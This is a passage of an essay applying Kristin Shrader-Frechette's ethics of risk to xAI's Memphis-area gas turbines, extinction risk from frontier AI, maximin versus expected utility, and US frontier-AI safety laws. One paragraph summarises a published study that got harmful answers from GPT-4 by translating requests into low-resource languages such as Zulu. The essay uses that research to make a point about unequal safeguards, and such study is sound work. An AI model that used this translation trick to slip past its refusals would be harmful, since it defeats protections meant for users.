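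The evidence on deaths is less one-sided. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles formed from the fleet's emissions cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use results from a more recent study of American adults. Because these particles travel, only half of the deaths occur within about 150 kilometres of the site. Even if Tennessee's whole share, about 1.5 deaths a year, fell on the 76,000 Tennesseans in the hotspot, each would face a yearly risk of about 1 in 50,000, so the true risk from these particles must be lower. The estimate leaves out asthma in children and the particles that come straight from the turbines, so it understates the harm to the neighbours. The study firmly establishes that mostly Black neighbourhoods breathe far more of the gas, but not that they suffer most of the deaths.

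The evidence is weaker still for the first data centre. A modelling study described in The Mainstream (2025) found fine particles up by only about 1 percent and other pollutants within national standards. Researchers who analysed satellite data for TIME found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3 percent, while peak levels had risen by 79 percent beside the site and by 9 percent in Boxtown. Most of the pollution was there before xAI, so opponents exaggerate if they attribute the area's ill health to the company. But Shrader-Frechette's point about small risks that add up applies, because fine particles in south-west Memphis were already at or near the federal limit.

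### The company's justification

Under Shrader-Frechette's principle, the difference in exposure is enough to require xAI to justify it. The turbines are not a natural hazard, so the only defences she leaves open to xAI are adequate compensation and the lack of a workable alternative.

The neighbours have received some benefits, but nobody has offered to pay them for the risk itself. NCRC, a community investment coalition, reports in *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk's xAI Economic Growth Claims as Pollution Concerns Grow* that Memphis expected $13 million in tax from xAI in the first year and allotted $3 million of it to postcodes within five miles. According to Fortune (2025), the company was also spending $80 million on a water recycling plant and $35 million on an electricity substation. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)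 reports that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, points to a $20 billion investment in Southaven that he says will create thousands of jobs. People from Memphis may get some of those jobs, but Mississippi collects the taxes, and most of the people in the hotspot live in Tennessee.

The company had a cleaner option, as it had already fitted catalytic equipment to 14 of the trailers. Qiang and colleagues calculate that over 30 years the equipment on a new turbine prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost. It does not pay for itself over a single temporary stay, which is the period Mississippi used to judge each turbine. The company might reply that it could not have obtained 55 more units with emission controls in time. Supply problems have delayed the permanent plant. But the company could also have waited, so its defence depends on the value of speed.

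xAI and the federal government put that value very high. Benzinga's *Elon Musk's xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's warning to the court that without the turbines Grok "would largely cease to function". The Defense Department called Grok's availability a matter of national security. This is a better argument than profit, because Shrader-Frechette allows other people's safety to outweigh a refusal. However, the department's declaration also described Grok as one of three models suitable for its classified networks. Somebody who wanted to justify the fumes would have to show why the other two could not have done the work for a year.

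The company says it cares about being a good neighbour. It has promised sound walls and silencers, and says it is replacing the mobile turbines as quickly as it can. The state and the company agreed in the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), signed in July, that operating without permits had broken no state rule. The order bars new mobile turbines and sets a retirement date for each existing one, the last in July 2027. It required the company to remove only 11 by the end of November 2026, so in the state's view 58 could lawfully remain at the start of December.

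The NAACP sued xAI in April under the Clean Air Act, seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On 30 October a federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the case. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports her ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources, although the regulator had told the company that they were. The Justice Department had sided with xAI and tried to end the case, but the court rejected that attempt on 19 October. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports that the department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government may end the suit. The court postponed an August hearing on whether to shut the turbines down at once. As of 22 November, the case page of Earthjustice, whose lawyers represent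 the NAACP, listed no ruling after 30 October.

If the NAACP wins, it will be because xAI lacked a permit, just as the residents of Forest Grove won because the government's paperwork was deficient. The Clean Air Act claim doesn't require anyone to justify putting the plant in these neighbourhoods. The 41 permanent turbines, which got their permit in March, will emit much less but will stand on the same site. Shrader-Frechette's participative requirement is also relevant. The state held a hearing in Southaven in February, but the NAACP complains that the permit meeting in March took place on an election day, nearly three hours from the people affected. The temporary turbines arrived without a hearing, and residents of Tennessee had no vote for the officials who exempted those turbines.

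### Towns that refused

Elsewhere, people have stopped data centres before they were built. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large data centre called Project Blue, after crowded meetings about its use of water and electricity. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on new data centres the same month. In December the council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected another proposed data centre.

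These votes come closer than anything in Southaven to what Shrader-Frechette asks for, because the people the building would affect, or their representatives, decided beforehand. But the votes may not make the distribution of risk fairer. Project Blue's developer went on to pursue the same site outside the city's jurisdiction, and if organised towns keep refusing, companies may build where residents have less power to object, as Been described with incinerators. Data centres don't follow this pattern consistently, though. The largest cluster in the United States is in Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the richest counties in the country. Memphis is therefore good evidence about one company and two regulators, but much weaker evidence about the industry.

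### If everyone would die together

Fumes drift over some streets and not others, but an AI that escaped human control and killed everyone would kill the company's shareholders along with the people of Boxtown. If only unequal risks need a defence, the principle of prima facie political equality appears not to apply to the worst thing frontier AI might do.

An equal chance of death is not enough to satisfy Shrader-Frechette's principle, because she also cares who receives the benefits and who has a part in the decision. The people who share the danger from frontier AI differ greatly in both. The founder of an AI company may own a stake worth billions of dollars, choose when to train the next model, and hear first if something goes wrong. A farmer in Bolivia has the same chance of being killed but none of these advantages. If her argument is extended to these two people, the arrangement is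 unequal even though the danger is equal.

Developers can answer that they face the danger too. This gives them a reason to be careful that the owners of the Louisiana plant, who lived far from Forest Grove, did not have, and it removes the suspicion that they are simply imposing a hazard on other people. But their willingness to take the risk shows only that a founder finds it worthwhile given a founder's share of the gains. A farmer with a smaller share might refuse the same risk.

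Disasters short of extinction would harm people unequally. A company that can pay for engineers will recover from a cyberattack sooner than a rural hospital, and a country with few doctors will lose more people to an engineered virus. Extinction would kill everyone, so the distributive half of Shrader-Frechette's principle applies least there.

### A gamble with the same odds and different stakes

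Even a risk of extinction can be unequal when it comes with a possible benefit. Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or add 20 years to every life, and that a woman of 70 and a boy of 10 would both otherwise live to 80. She has 10 years left and would have 30 after a success, so the gamble raises her expected years if the risk of death is below 67 percent (1 − 10/30). The boy has 70 years left and would have 90, so the gamble raises his expected years only if the risk is below 22 percent (1 − 70/90).

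At a 10 percent risk, both gain. Her expected remaining years rise from 10 to 27, and his from 70 to 81. At 40 percent, hers still rise, to 18, but his fall to 54. Although both face the same chance of dying, launching the AI at that risk would favour her at his expense.

Frankena's test, which allows an inequality that promotes equality in the long run, gives an odd result here. At a 40 percent risk of death, the gap between their expected remaining years shrinks from 60 to 36, so the gamble seems to make them more equal, and certain death would make them perfectly equal. If we compare whole lives instead, the gamble makes them less equal. Without it both live to 80, but with it she can expect to reach 88 and he can expect to reach 64. Whole lives seem the fairer measure, since she has already had 60 years that he has not. The looser version of the test, which asks whether everyone benefits,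 including those who fare worse than others, works better than either calculation. The gamble passes that test at a 10 percent risk and fails it at 40 percent.

Nick Bostrom would say that the invented prize is far too small. With the 1,400 years he considers possible, the woman gains expected years of life at any risk below about 99 percent and the boy at any risk below 95, so the conflict between them almost disappears. This is the strongest argument that a dangerous launch could serve the people who already exist. It depends on the assumptions that a success would bring much longer lives and that the people exposed to the risk would get them.

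In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long society should use an AI that makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. In his simplest model, a year of life is initially worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times richer and would have run about a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds less than the one before, at a rate many economists find plausible, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. The acceptable risk rises back to around a quarter if AI also halves death rates, because people are then accepting a chance of death for a chance of longer life.

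These figures are for an average person. Under the more cautious assumption, the same formula implies that somebody with a quarter of the average income should want the AI to run for about 18 years and accept a risk of 17 percent, while somebody with twice the average should not want to start it. So the poor could have more reason than the rich to take the gamble, which is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint that rich companies are gambling with poor people's lives. This conclusion holds only if the poor person's income would grow by 10 percent a year. If none of the growth reached her, no risk would be worth taking.

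Shrader-Frechette would not accept either calculation as permission to impose the risk, even at odds that raised everybody's expected years. She argued that a plant's total benefit does not excuse the harm to its victims, and her reasons hold here too, though she never applied them to superintelligence. An expected 81 years is an average over a long life and an immediate death. If things go badly, the boy dies at 10 and nobody is left to compensate or be compensated. A chance of benefit might be fair compensation for such a risk, but only if the person bearing the risk judged it so. Bostrom's and Jones's calculations can show people what they stand to gain, but they don't give a company the right to make that judgment for them.

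Refusing to launch would also decide for the 70-year-old woman, who might have gained from the launch. Shrader-Frechette's view doesn't resolve this difficulty, but it explains why an open decision, in which both the old and the young count, would be better than a private one with the same result.

### Who gains, and whom the safeguards protect

The history of HIV treatment offers some evidence about whether the gains would reach everyone. Effective drug combinations came into use in rich countries in 1996. By the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them, out of some 4 million who needed them. Prices then fell and governments and donors paid for treatment, so more than 20 million Africans now receive it. The benefit did arrive, but only after millions had died. A delay of eight years would use up most of the time the woman of 70 had left.

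AI may spread faster, because people need only a phone to use it. Microsoft estimated that about a quarter of working-age people in the richer countries of the global North used generative AI in late 2025, compared with about 14 percent in the global South. That gap is large, but much smaller than the gap in income. Use is also a poor measure of benefit, and a trial in Sierra Leone suggests that a poor country can gain a great deal from a frontier model. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised pupils' maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress.

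The stronger pupils gained most, however, so the tutor may have narrowed the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries while widening the gap between pupils in the same classroom. Under the looser version of Frankena's test, this is acceptable if the weaker pupils also learned more than they otherwise would have. The evidence is also limited to a single eight-week trial run by the company that makes the tutor. Better maths scores in Freetown do not make up for a risk to someone in Malawi whose school has no tutor. Compensation has to reach the people who bear the risk, and no developer has yet tried to make sure that it does.

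Developers' safeguards can be unequal in the same way. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and submitted them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They got harmful answers to 79 percent of the requests by trying several of these languages, compared with under 1 percent in English. Anyone with a translation program could use this method against anyone else, so the result does not show that Zulu speakers were in more danger.

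A study by Yue Deng and colleagues the same year addresses the question more directly. They found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in less common languages as in widely used ones, even when the user was not trying to defeat the safeguards. Someone asking about an overdose in Bengali would therefore have been less protected than someone asking in English. Both studies tested models that companies have long since replaced, and newer ones handle many more languages, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the gap now. Developers could close it mostly by translating the tests and training on the results before release. A developer that found such a gap and released the model anyway could hardly claim that it had no workable alternative.

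## Who should get the benefit of the doubt when a danger is uncertain?

The comparison between the woman of 70 and the boy of 10 assumed that everyone knew the risk of death, whether it was 10 percent or 40. Nobody has such a figure for superintelligence, and Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* that assessors often lack one for reactors and chemicals too. She separates three situations. Under certainty, people know what a choice will lead to, as reactor operators know that they will produce radioactive waste. Under risk, in her narrower sense of the word, they know the probability of each outcome, as in a bet on a fair coin. Under uncertainty, they don't know the probabilities, or know them only partly. She thinks people make most decisions about hazardous technologies under uncertainty. Someone must then choose which mistake to guard against, and she would give the benefit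 of the doubt to the people exposed to the danger.

### The record of expert estimates

Her main evidence that experts' probabilities are unreliable is WASH-1400, the 1975 reactor study that Norman Rasmussen directed for the NRC and Roger Cooke checked. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000. Checking that figure directly would take thousands of years of reactor operation, but it depended on estimates of how often particular parts and systems fail. Thirty experts estimated failure rates for sixty components, including the chance that a section of high-quality steel pipe more than three inches wide would rupture in a given hour. On average, the highest estimate for a component was about 168,000 times the lowest. A few extreme cases can produce an average that large, but experts who were pessimistic about one component also tended to be pessimistic about others, so their errors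 would not cancel out.

Some of the smaller estimates could be tested. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had worked out from operating experience how often seven kinds of failure happened, including losses of coolant and failures of the emergency systems that pump water into the reactor. Cooke found that all seven rates fell outside the study's 90 percent confidence bands. If the bands had been accurate and the errors unrelated, the chance of this would have been 1 in 10 million. If the errors were related, the chance would have been higher, but at most 1 in 10.

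The check shows that the study's uncertainty bands were much too narrow. That alone doesn't show that reactors were more dangerous than the study estimated, because a true rate can lie above or below its band. When the NRC reassessed five plants in 1990, it concluded that they did better than its safety goals.

Shrader-Frechette thinks overconfidence is common. She cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people with statistical training make many of the same errors as laypeople, such as expecting a small sample to resemble the whole population. Engineers also overlook ways that separate safeguards can fail together. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, one fire damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems. For methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, an industry model gave a yearly risk of death of 3.7 in 100 million, and a more conventional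 model gave 4.1 in a million. The second figure is about 110 times the first, and only the second was high enough that regulators would normally act.

Shrader-Frechette proposes checking experts' past estimates and giving more weight to those who did well. American weather forecasters have published probabilities since 1965, and when a good forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains about 70 percent of the time. The proposal is sensible, but it assumes that probabilities are worth improving. That is in tension with maximin, the rule she recommends for uncertain dangers, because maximin ignores probabilities.

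### Expected utility, maximin and the flight to Chicago

In the 1970s, a study sponsored by the Ford Foundation and the Mitre Corporation favoured nuclear power, while one by the Union of Concerned Scientists opposed it. Shrader-Frechette reports that the two studies agreed on the probabilities and consequences of accidents but used different decision rules. The Ford-Mitre study maximised expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists used maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome was least bad. Since the studies agreed on the probabilities, this was hardly a case of uncertainty, but it shows that the choice of rule can reverse the conclusion.

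John Harsanyi thought maximin was plainly irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash. If there are no other dangers, the worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death. Anyone who followed maximin would have to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job.

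Expected utility allows a trade-off. Suppose the poor job is worth 40, the excellent one 100, and death −600,000. Chicago is then the better choice if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 10,000, and the real chance on an airliner is far lower. Harsanyi mainly objects that maximin makes a choice depend entirely on an unlikely event. Under maximin, a 1 in 10 chance counts the same as 1 in a billion, and only a zero chance counts differently.

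Shrader-Frechette first replies that driving is more dangerous than flying, so Harsanyi's example is artificial. This doesn't help her, because if the New Yorker might be killed in traffic on the way to the dull job, death is the worst outcome of both choices and maximin gives no reason to prefer either. She then points out that Harsanyi stipulated that a crash is very unlikely, so his example concerns known risks and not uncertainty. That is fair, but officials are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities either. They may not know the chance of a core melt to within a factor of a hundred and still be confident that it is less than one in two this year.

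Her most important reply is that the traveller chooses the flight, whereas a government that licenses a liquefied gas terminal imposes the danger on other people. She presents this as a sharper version of the philosopher John Rawls's objection that Harsanyi's example was too small in scale, though Harsanyi's postscript shows that Rawls was answering different examples, about doctors and schools. Harsanyi replied to Rawls that moral principles cannot change once a situation involves more than some number of people. This doesn't answer Shrader-Frechette, whose distinction concerns consent. But consent is a reason to ask the people near the terminal what they want. They might prefer a small gamble with a large reward, and an official who applied maximin for them would also be deciding without their consent.

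Shrader-Frechette also disagrees with Harsanyi (1978) about the sure-thing principle. As she states it, one should choose an option that turns out better than another in some circumstances and never turns out worse. Harsanyi regards this as a compelling requirement for serious policy decisions. She objects that it depends only on outcomes, not on how people reach a decision. If two equally sick patients need one kidney, for example, tossing a coin is fairer than giving it to the first patient, though either way one patient lives and one dies. A defender of the principle could count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, and the dispute would then be about what to value.

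### The gas leak

Harsanyi claimed that whenever the two rules lead to different choices, maximin gives the unreasonable one. Shrader-Frechette answers with an invented case. A night foreman at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia finds a leak in a canister of toxic gas. A safety crew of five will try to repair it within half an hour. Federal rules and the company's lease require the foreman to warn the sheriff, who would evacuate the area. If the foreman warns him and the repair fails, nobody dies, but the publicity costs the foreman and the crew their jobs. If he stays silent and the repair succeeds, each of the six gets a $25,000 bonus. If he stays silent and it fails, ten residents of a nearby nursing home die and the six lose their jobs anyway. She assigns these values:

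| | Leak repaired in time | Leak not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the sheriff | 16 | 4 |
| Stay silent | 38 | −16 |

The foreman doesn't know whether the repair will work, so he gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Warning then has an expected utility of 10, and silence has 11, so he stays silent. The safety engineer uses maximin. The worst outcome of warning is 4 and the worst outcome of silence is −16, so he would call the sheriff. Shrader-Frechette concludes that maximin gives the better decision here.

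The engineer is clearly right, but the foreman's mistake is in the table's values. If the repair fails after a warning, the outcome drops from 16 to 4, so the six jobs count for 12 units, or two each. The ten deaths lower it from 4 to −16, so they count for 20 units, also two each. A resident's life therefore counts the same in the table as an employee's job. The bonuses and sparing people a fright together count for 22 units, more than all ten lives.

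With these values, the two choices are equal when the chance of repair is about 0.48, and the foreman's guess of 0.5 is just above it. If a life were worth ten jobs, silence would be the better choice only if he were more than 90 percent sure of the repair. American agencies use $10 million for each death avoided, which makes the ten lives worth $100 million, while the bonuses are worth $150,000. Leaving aside the fright, he would then need to be more than 99.8 percent sure, even if the bonuses counted as a gain to society rather than a transfer from the company to its staff. Anyone who uses expected utility with defensible values will therefore also call the sheriff.

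Shrader-Frechette expects the objection that the foreman was selfish. She answers that he may have wanted to avoid a panic, or may have found it impossible to compare other people's lives on a single scale. Either might explain his mistake but would not make his values acceptable. Harsanyi required moral judgments to give everybody's interests equal weight, and the foreman didn't do that. Her own reasons for the warning do not depend on maximin. They are that the law requires it, the company promised it, and the residents have a right to know.

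Her later defence of a related method also suggests that the fault lies in the values. Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that the method is a neutral calculation, and that its bad results come from its users' political and ethical assumptions. Users could give a violation of someone's rights a very large or even infinite negative value. An infinite value would go too far, because if two options each carry any chance of such a violation, both have an expected utility of minus infinity and the method can't rank them.

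Maximin does have a practical advantage in the gas leak, because the foreman only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst. He cannot justify silence by adjusting a probability from 0.47 to 0.5, or by adding a few units for avoiding panic. A rule that needs fewer numbers is harder to abuse when the people who supply them also gain from the result.

### The careless reactor operators

Shrader-Frechette's second table supports a different argument. When people know nothing about which of several possibilities is true, some theorists would have them treat the possibilities as equally likely. She thinks that this "equiprobability assumption" could lead to disaster, and illustrates it with a choice about nuclear power:

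| | Operators are careless | Operators are careful |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using reactors | −200 (more than 100,000 people could die) | 250 (a good source of electricity) |
| Stop using them | 10 (financial loss) | 30 (financial loss) |

If the chance of carelessness is 0.5, keeping the reactors has an expected utility of 25 and stopping has 20, so keeping them is the better choice. If the chance is really 0.6, the figures become −20 and 18, and keeping them is a serious mistake.

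The answer changes when the chance of carelessness reaches about 0.51, so a tiny error in the probability can reverse it. The threshold is close to one half because reactors are ahead by 220 with careful operators and behind by 210 with careless ones. If the worst outcome were −2,000 instead of −200, reactors would lose once the chance of carelessness passed about 10 percent. Carelessness doesn't always cause an accident, so the −200 must be an average over cases with and without an accident, but she doesn't say how she reached it.

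The example does show that treating ignorance as even odds can be dangerous. It is less effective against expected utility, because she relies on expected utility herself, recalculated with the true probability, to show that the decision was wrong. She also applies the equiprobability assumption to a different subject from Harsanyi's. He used it to compare societies by imagining that a person had an equal chance of being anyone in them. He didn't need to assume that half of all reactor operators are careless, and a Bayesian (someone who uses probability to express degrees of belief) would look at their records and revise the guess.

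Under maximin, the reactors would close even if the chance of carelessness were one in a million. If the table's values are right, closing them would give up almost 220 units of benefit to avoid an expected loss of a tiny fraction of one unit.

### When maximin is reasonable

Part of Shrader-Frechette's case for maximin rests on equality. She compares two imaginary societies of 1,000 people. In the first, 100 workers do all the dangerous labour and have a welfare of 1 each, while the remaining 900 people have 90 each, for an average of 81.1. In the second, everyone takes turns at the dangerous labour and has a welfare of 35. Someone who maximises average welfare must prefer the first society, but maximin requires choosing the second, because its worst-off members have 35 rather than 1.

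The second does seem fairer, but nothing in the example is uncertain. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, warns that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty are "two very different things". Shrader-Frechette treats them together, and they can conflict. Suppose a town could store toxic waste beside a poor street, where it would certainly cause mild illness, or at a shared site, where there is a small chance of a fire that would endanger everyone's life. Someone concerned for the worst-off might choose the shared site, while someone trying to avoid the worst outcome would choose the poor street.

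Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a standard of fairness. He imagined a doctor with one dose of antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. He argued that giving the dose to the worse-off patient would waste it, since it would prolong that patient's life by only a few months. Shrader-Frechette grants the point but replies, correctly, that the doctor knows both patients' prospects, so the case does not involve uncertainty. Moehler (2018) concludes that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi wins the dispute outright, because the choice of rule depends on moral ideals that each side must defend first.

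Rawls himself thought maximin suited only some uncertain choices. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he described three features of those situations: people have good reason to distrust estimates of the probabilities, they care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later built a precautionary principle for environmental policy on these conditions.

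The gas leak meets Rawls's conditions well, since the bonuses matter little beside the lives. A carcinogenic food dye also meets them if another dye works nearly as well. Harsanyi's traveller fails the first condition, because airlines have long safety records, and the second, because the Chicago job is much better. Nuclear power is a harder case, which depends largely on whether people could get enough clean electricity another way. Rawls's conditions keep most of what is attractive in Shrader-Frechette's rule, but applying them requires judging how much the gains matter, which people dispute.

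### Industry risk and public risk

In the following chapter, Shrader-Frechette asks which kind of error officials should try hardest to avoid. A scientist testing a chemical usually starts from the hypothesis that it is harmless. Rejecting that hypothesis when it is true is a type I error, and the public loses a safe product. Shrader-Frechette calls the chance of this error industry risk, because the producer bears much of the loss. Failing to reject the hypothesis when it is false is a type II error, and people go on using a dangerous product. She calls the chance of this error public risk.

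Ordinary scientific practice guards much more carefully against false alarms than against missed dangers. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 normally develop a certain cancer, and that a chemical raises the number to 15. Researchers follow 1,000 exposed people and report a hazard only if they find at least 16 cases, which keeps the chance of a false alarm just under 5 percent. They will then fail to detect the harm about 57 percent of the time. A larger study would detect it more often, but it would cost more, and people would remain exposed while it ran.

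The fungicide ethylene dibromide shows how delaying regulation can endanger people. By Shrader-Frechette's account, assessors had established by 1973 that it caused cancer, but the government took more than another decade to restrict it. During that time, residues appeared in bread and flour, and some assessors predicted up to 200,000 cancers a year. After the restriction, industry switched to methyl bromide, a closely related chemical that nobody had yet regulated.

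Shrader-Frechette uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. At first she means, as scientists do, a report of harm where none exists. A few pages later she means a judgment that an unsafe technology is acceptable. She recommends minimising false positives in the second sense, so a reader who assumes the first will think she is defending industry.

She considers two reasons for preferring to guard against type I errors. The first is that scientists do so. She answers that scientists who wait for better evidence risk only a delay in knowledge, while a regulator who waits is deciding what happens to people in the meantime. The second is that criminal courts would rather acquit a guilty defendant than convict an innocent one. Courts protect defendants because they are vulnerable and could lose their liberty or their lives. She argues that with a hazardous technology the public is the vulnerable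 party, since industry mainly stands to lose money. Her answer about science seems complete, but her answer about trials holds only where a rejected product would not itself have protected anyone.

### Her eight reasons

Shrader-Frechette gives at least eight reasons for minimising public risk. They run roughly as follows:

1. Protecting people from harm is more basic than providing them with benefits.
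2. Those who make and use a technology get most of its benefits, so they should bear most of its risks.
3. The public has less money and information than industry, and officials often deny that a danger exists.
4. People have legal rights to bodily security and due process.
5. Some harms, such as death, are incompensable, so nobody should impose them without consent.
6. In a democracy, as in medicine, the people who bear a risk should decide whether to accept it.
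7. Consumers are entitled to make their own choices, and experts have no paternalistic grounds for exposing a cautious public to more danger.
8. Overriding the public leads to civil disobedience and long disputes, like the one over the Seabrook reactor in New Hampshire.

The third has the best evidence. In 1973 a toxic flame retardant got into cattle feed in Michigan, which later led to protests over contaminated cattle. When farmers complained, reporters checked with the state's farm bureau and agriculture department, which said the farmers were wrong. Even local papers took two years to publish detailed articles, and nine million people ate contaminated meat. Officials were also slow to act on mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. In such cases the company can delay a decision more easily than the victims can speed one up, so a rule that favours the victims partly corrects the imbalance.

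The second is the most doubtful. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and most of the rest went to consumers. Shrader-Frechette could reply that the consumers who benefit are often not the people who live beside the factory. That would be a good reason to compensate the neighbours, but a weaker reason to favour rejecting new products in general.

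The sixth and seventh support letting the public decide, but the public may not choose caution. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning saccharin because it caused cancer in rats, and so many people objected that Congress stopped the ban. If consumers have a right to make their own mistakes, that decision was theirs. The eighth is a practical consideration that industry could also use, by threatening to close a plant if regulators are strict.

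A dispute over steel mills shows why the general rule still matters. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on coke oven emissions, which cause lung cancer. Assessors who worked for the industry replied that even the agency's highest estimate meant only one extra cancer per 1,000 nearby residents over their lives, a rise of about 2 percent, which they said was too small for epidemiologists to detect. Shrader-Frechette calls that false because government epidemiologists typically find risks of one in a million. This is a mistake, since regulators usually calculate such small risks from the effects of larger doses. To detect a rise from 50 cancers to 51 per 1,000 reliably, researchers would need to follow more than half a million people in each of two groups. But even if no study could detect the increase, it would mean 100 more cancers among 100,000 residents, and the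 industry's assessors gave no reason why the residents should accept them.

### When rejecting a technology costs lives

Shrader-Frechette's comparison of the two errors depends on the claim that a wrong rejection costs mainly money. This is true of a fungicide with a safe substitute, but not of a vaccine. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Most came from air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. By her definition, people exposed to coal smoke also bear a public risk, since they are using an unsafe technology. To minimise public risk, officials therefore have to compare a new technology with whatever people will use if it is refused.

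One answer is that her preference for minimising public risk is prima facie, and she says the benefits at stake must count in each case. Another is her comparison of economic arguments for accepting danger with the claim that abolishing slavery would ruin the South. She also quotes Thomson's view that it is "morally indecent" to make people in a fairly rich society choose between such evils. The comparison works against a company that wants cheaper steel, but it fails when both choices would kill people, and calling the situation indecent doesn't help an official choose between them. Shrader-Frechette later wrote that a risk-free society is impossible and that there are not enough resources to save every life. If so, money spent on avoiding one improbable disaster could sometimes have saved more people elsewhere.

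In her earlier book, Shrader-Frechette answers the objection about cost by arguing that disasters like the one in Bhopal, India, are very expensive too, and that under uncertainty nobody knows that the worst case is improbable. The first point is right, but the second would justify unlimited spending on any imaginable disaster.

Maximin can't guide a choice when every option has the same worst outcome. Superintelligence, to which Shrader-Frechette never applied her argument, is an example. Building it might kill everyone, but without it an engineered pandemic might also kill everyone, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either choice. Few people would accept that it therefore doesn't matter which we choose. Anyone who opposes building superintelligence on safety grounds has to judge that extinction is more likely with it than without it. That judgment of probability may be rough, such as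 "several times more likely", but a rough one is often enough.

### How much proof

Shrader-Frechette puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the public to bear the risk, but she never says how much proof is enough. Her legal comparisons offer two standards, the civil one of "more probable than not" and the criminal one of "beyond reasonable doubt". A company could fairly easily meet the first for almost any technology, but the second may be impossible to meet for a rare catastrophe. To show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the chance of a core melt is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, the nuclear industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without one. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and several have melted.

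A regulator could use expected utility to decide how sure it must be that a technology is safe before approving it. Suppose the technology would bring a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it is not. Approving it is worthwhile only if the probability that it is safe exceeds *L*/(*L* + *B*). If the possible loss equals the benefit, the threshold is 50 percent, as in a civil case. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, the threshold is about 99 percent. The public therefore gets more benefit of the doubt when it has more to lose, and the regulator could raise the threshold again for harms that people haven't agreed to bear. The threshold still depends on honest figures for *L* and *B*, so a company that supplied both would be setting its own standard of proof.

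## Have AI developers carried the burden of proof?

American laws largely let frontier AI developers set their own standard of proof, because the developers supply their own figures for the benefits and dangers of their technology. The largest developers must publicly explain how they manage the worst dangers, but they don't have to convince anyone before they release a model. Shrader-Frechette's burden of proof demands more than an explanation, because whoever bears it loses if the justification is inadequate. She wrote long before these laws existed, so applying her rule to them extends her argument.

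### Explaining and proving

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It puts its heaviest duties on developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenue above $500 million a year (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Such a developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it will respond. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The developer chooses the thresholds, carries out the assessment and judges whether the results are good enough. The state can penalise it for misleading statements or for breaking its own framework, but no official has to approve the framework or the model.

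An analysis for the California Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, contained a similar prohibition. An amendment signed in March 2026 replaced that text. The frameworks and reports the act now requires are identical to California's, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

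Illinois goes further with SB 315. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, auditors will see unredacted documents and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements. This provides a check on things the public can't see, but an auditor could find that a developer had fully followed its framework and still think the model dangerous. The penalties are also small. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about what OpenAI took in every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

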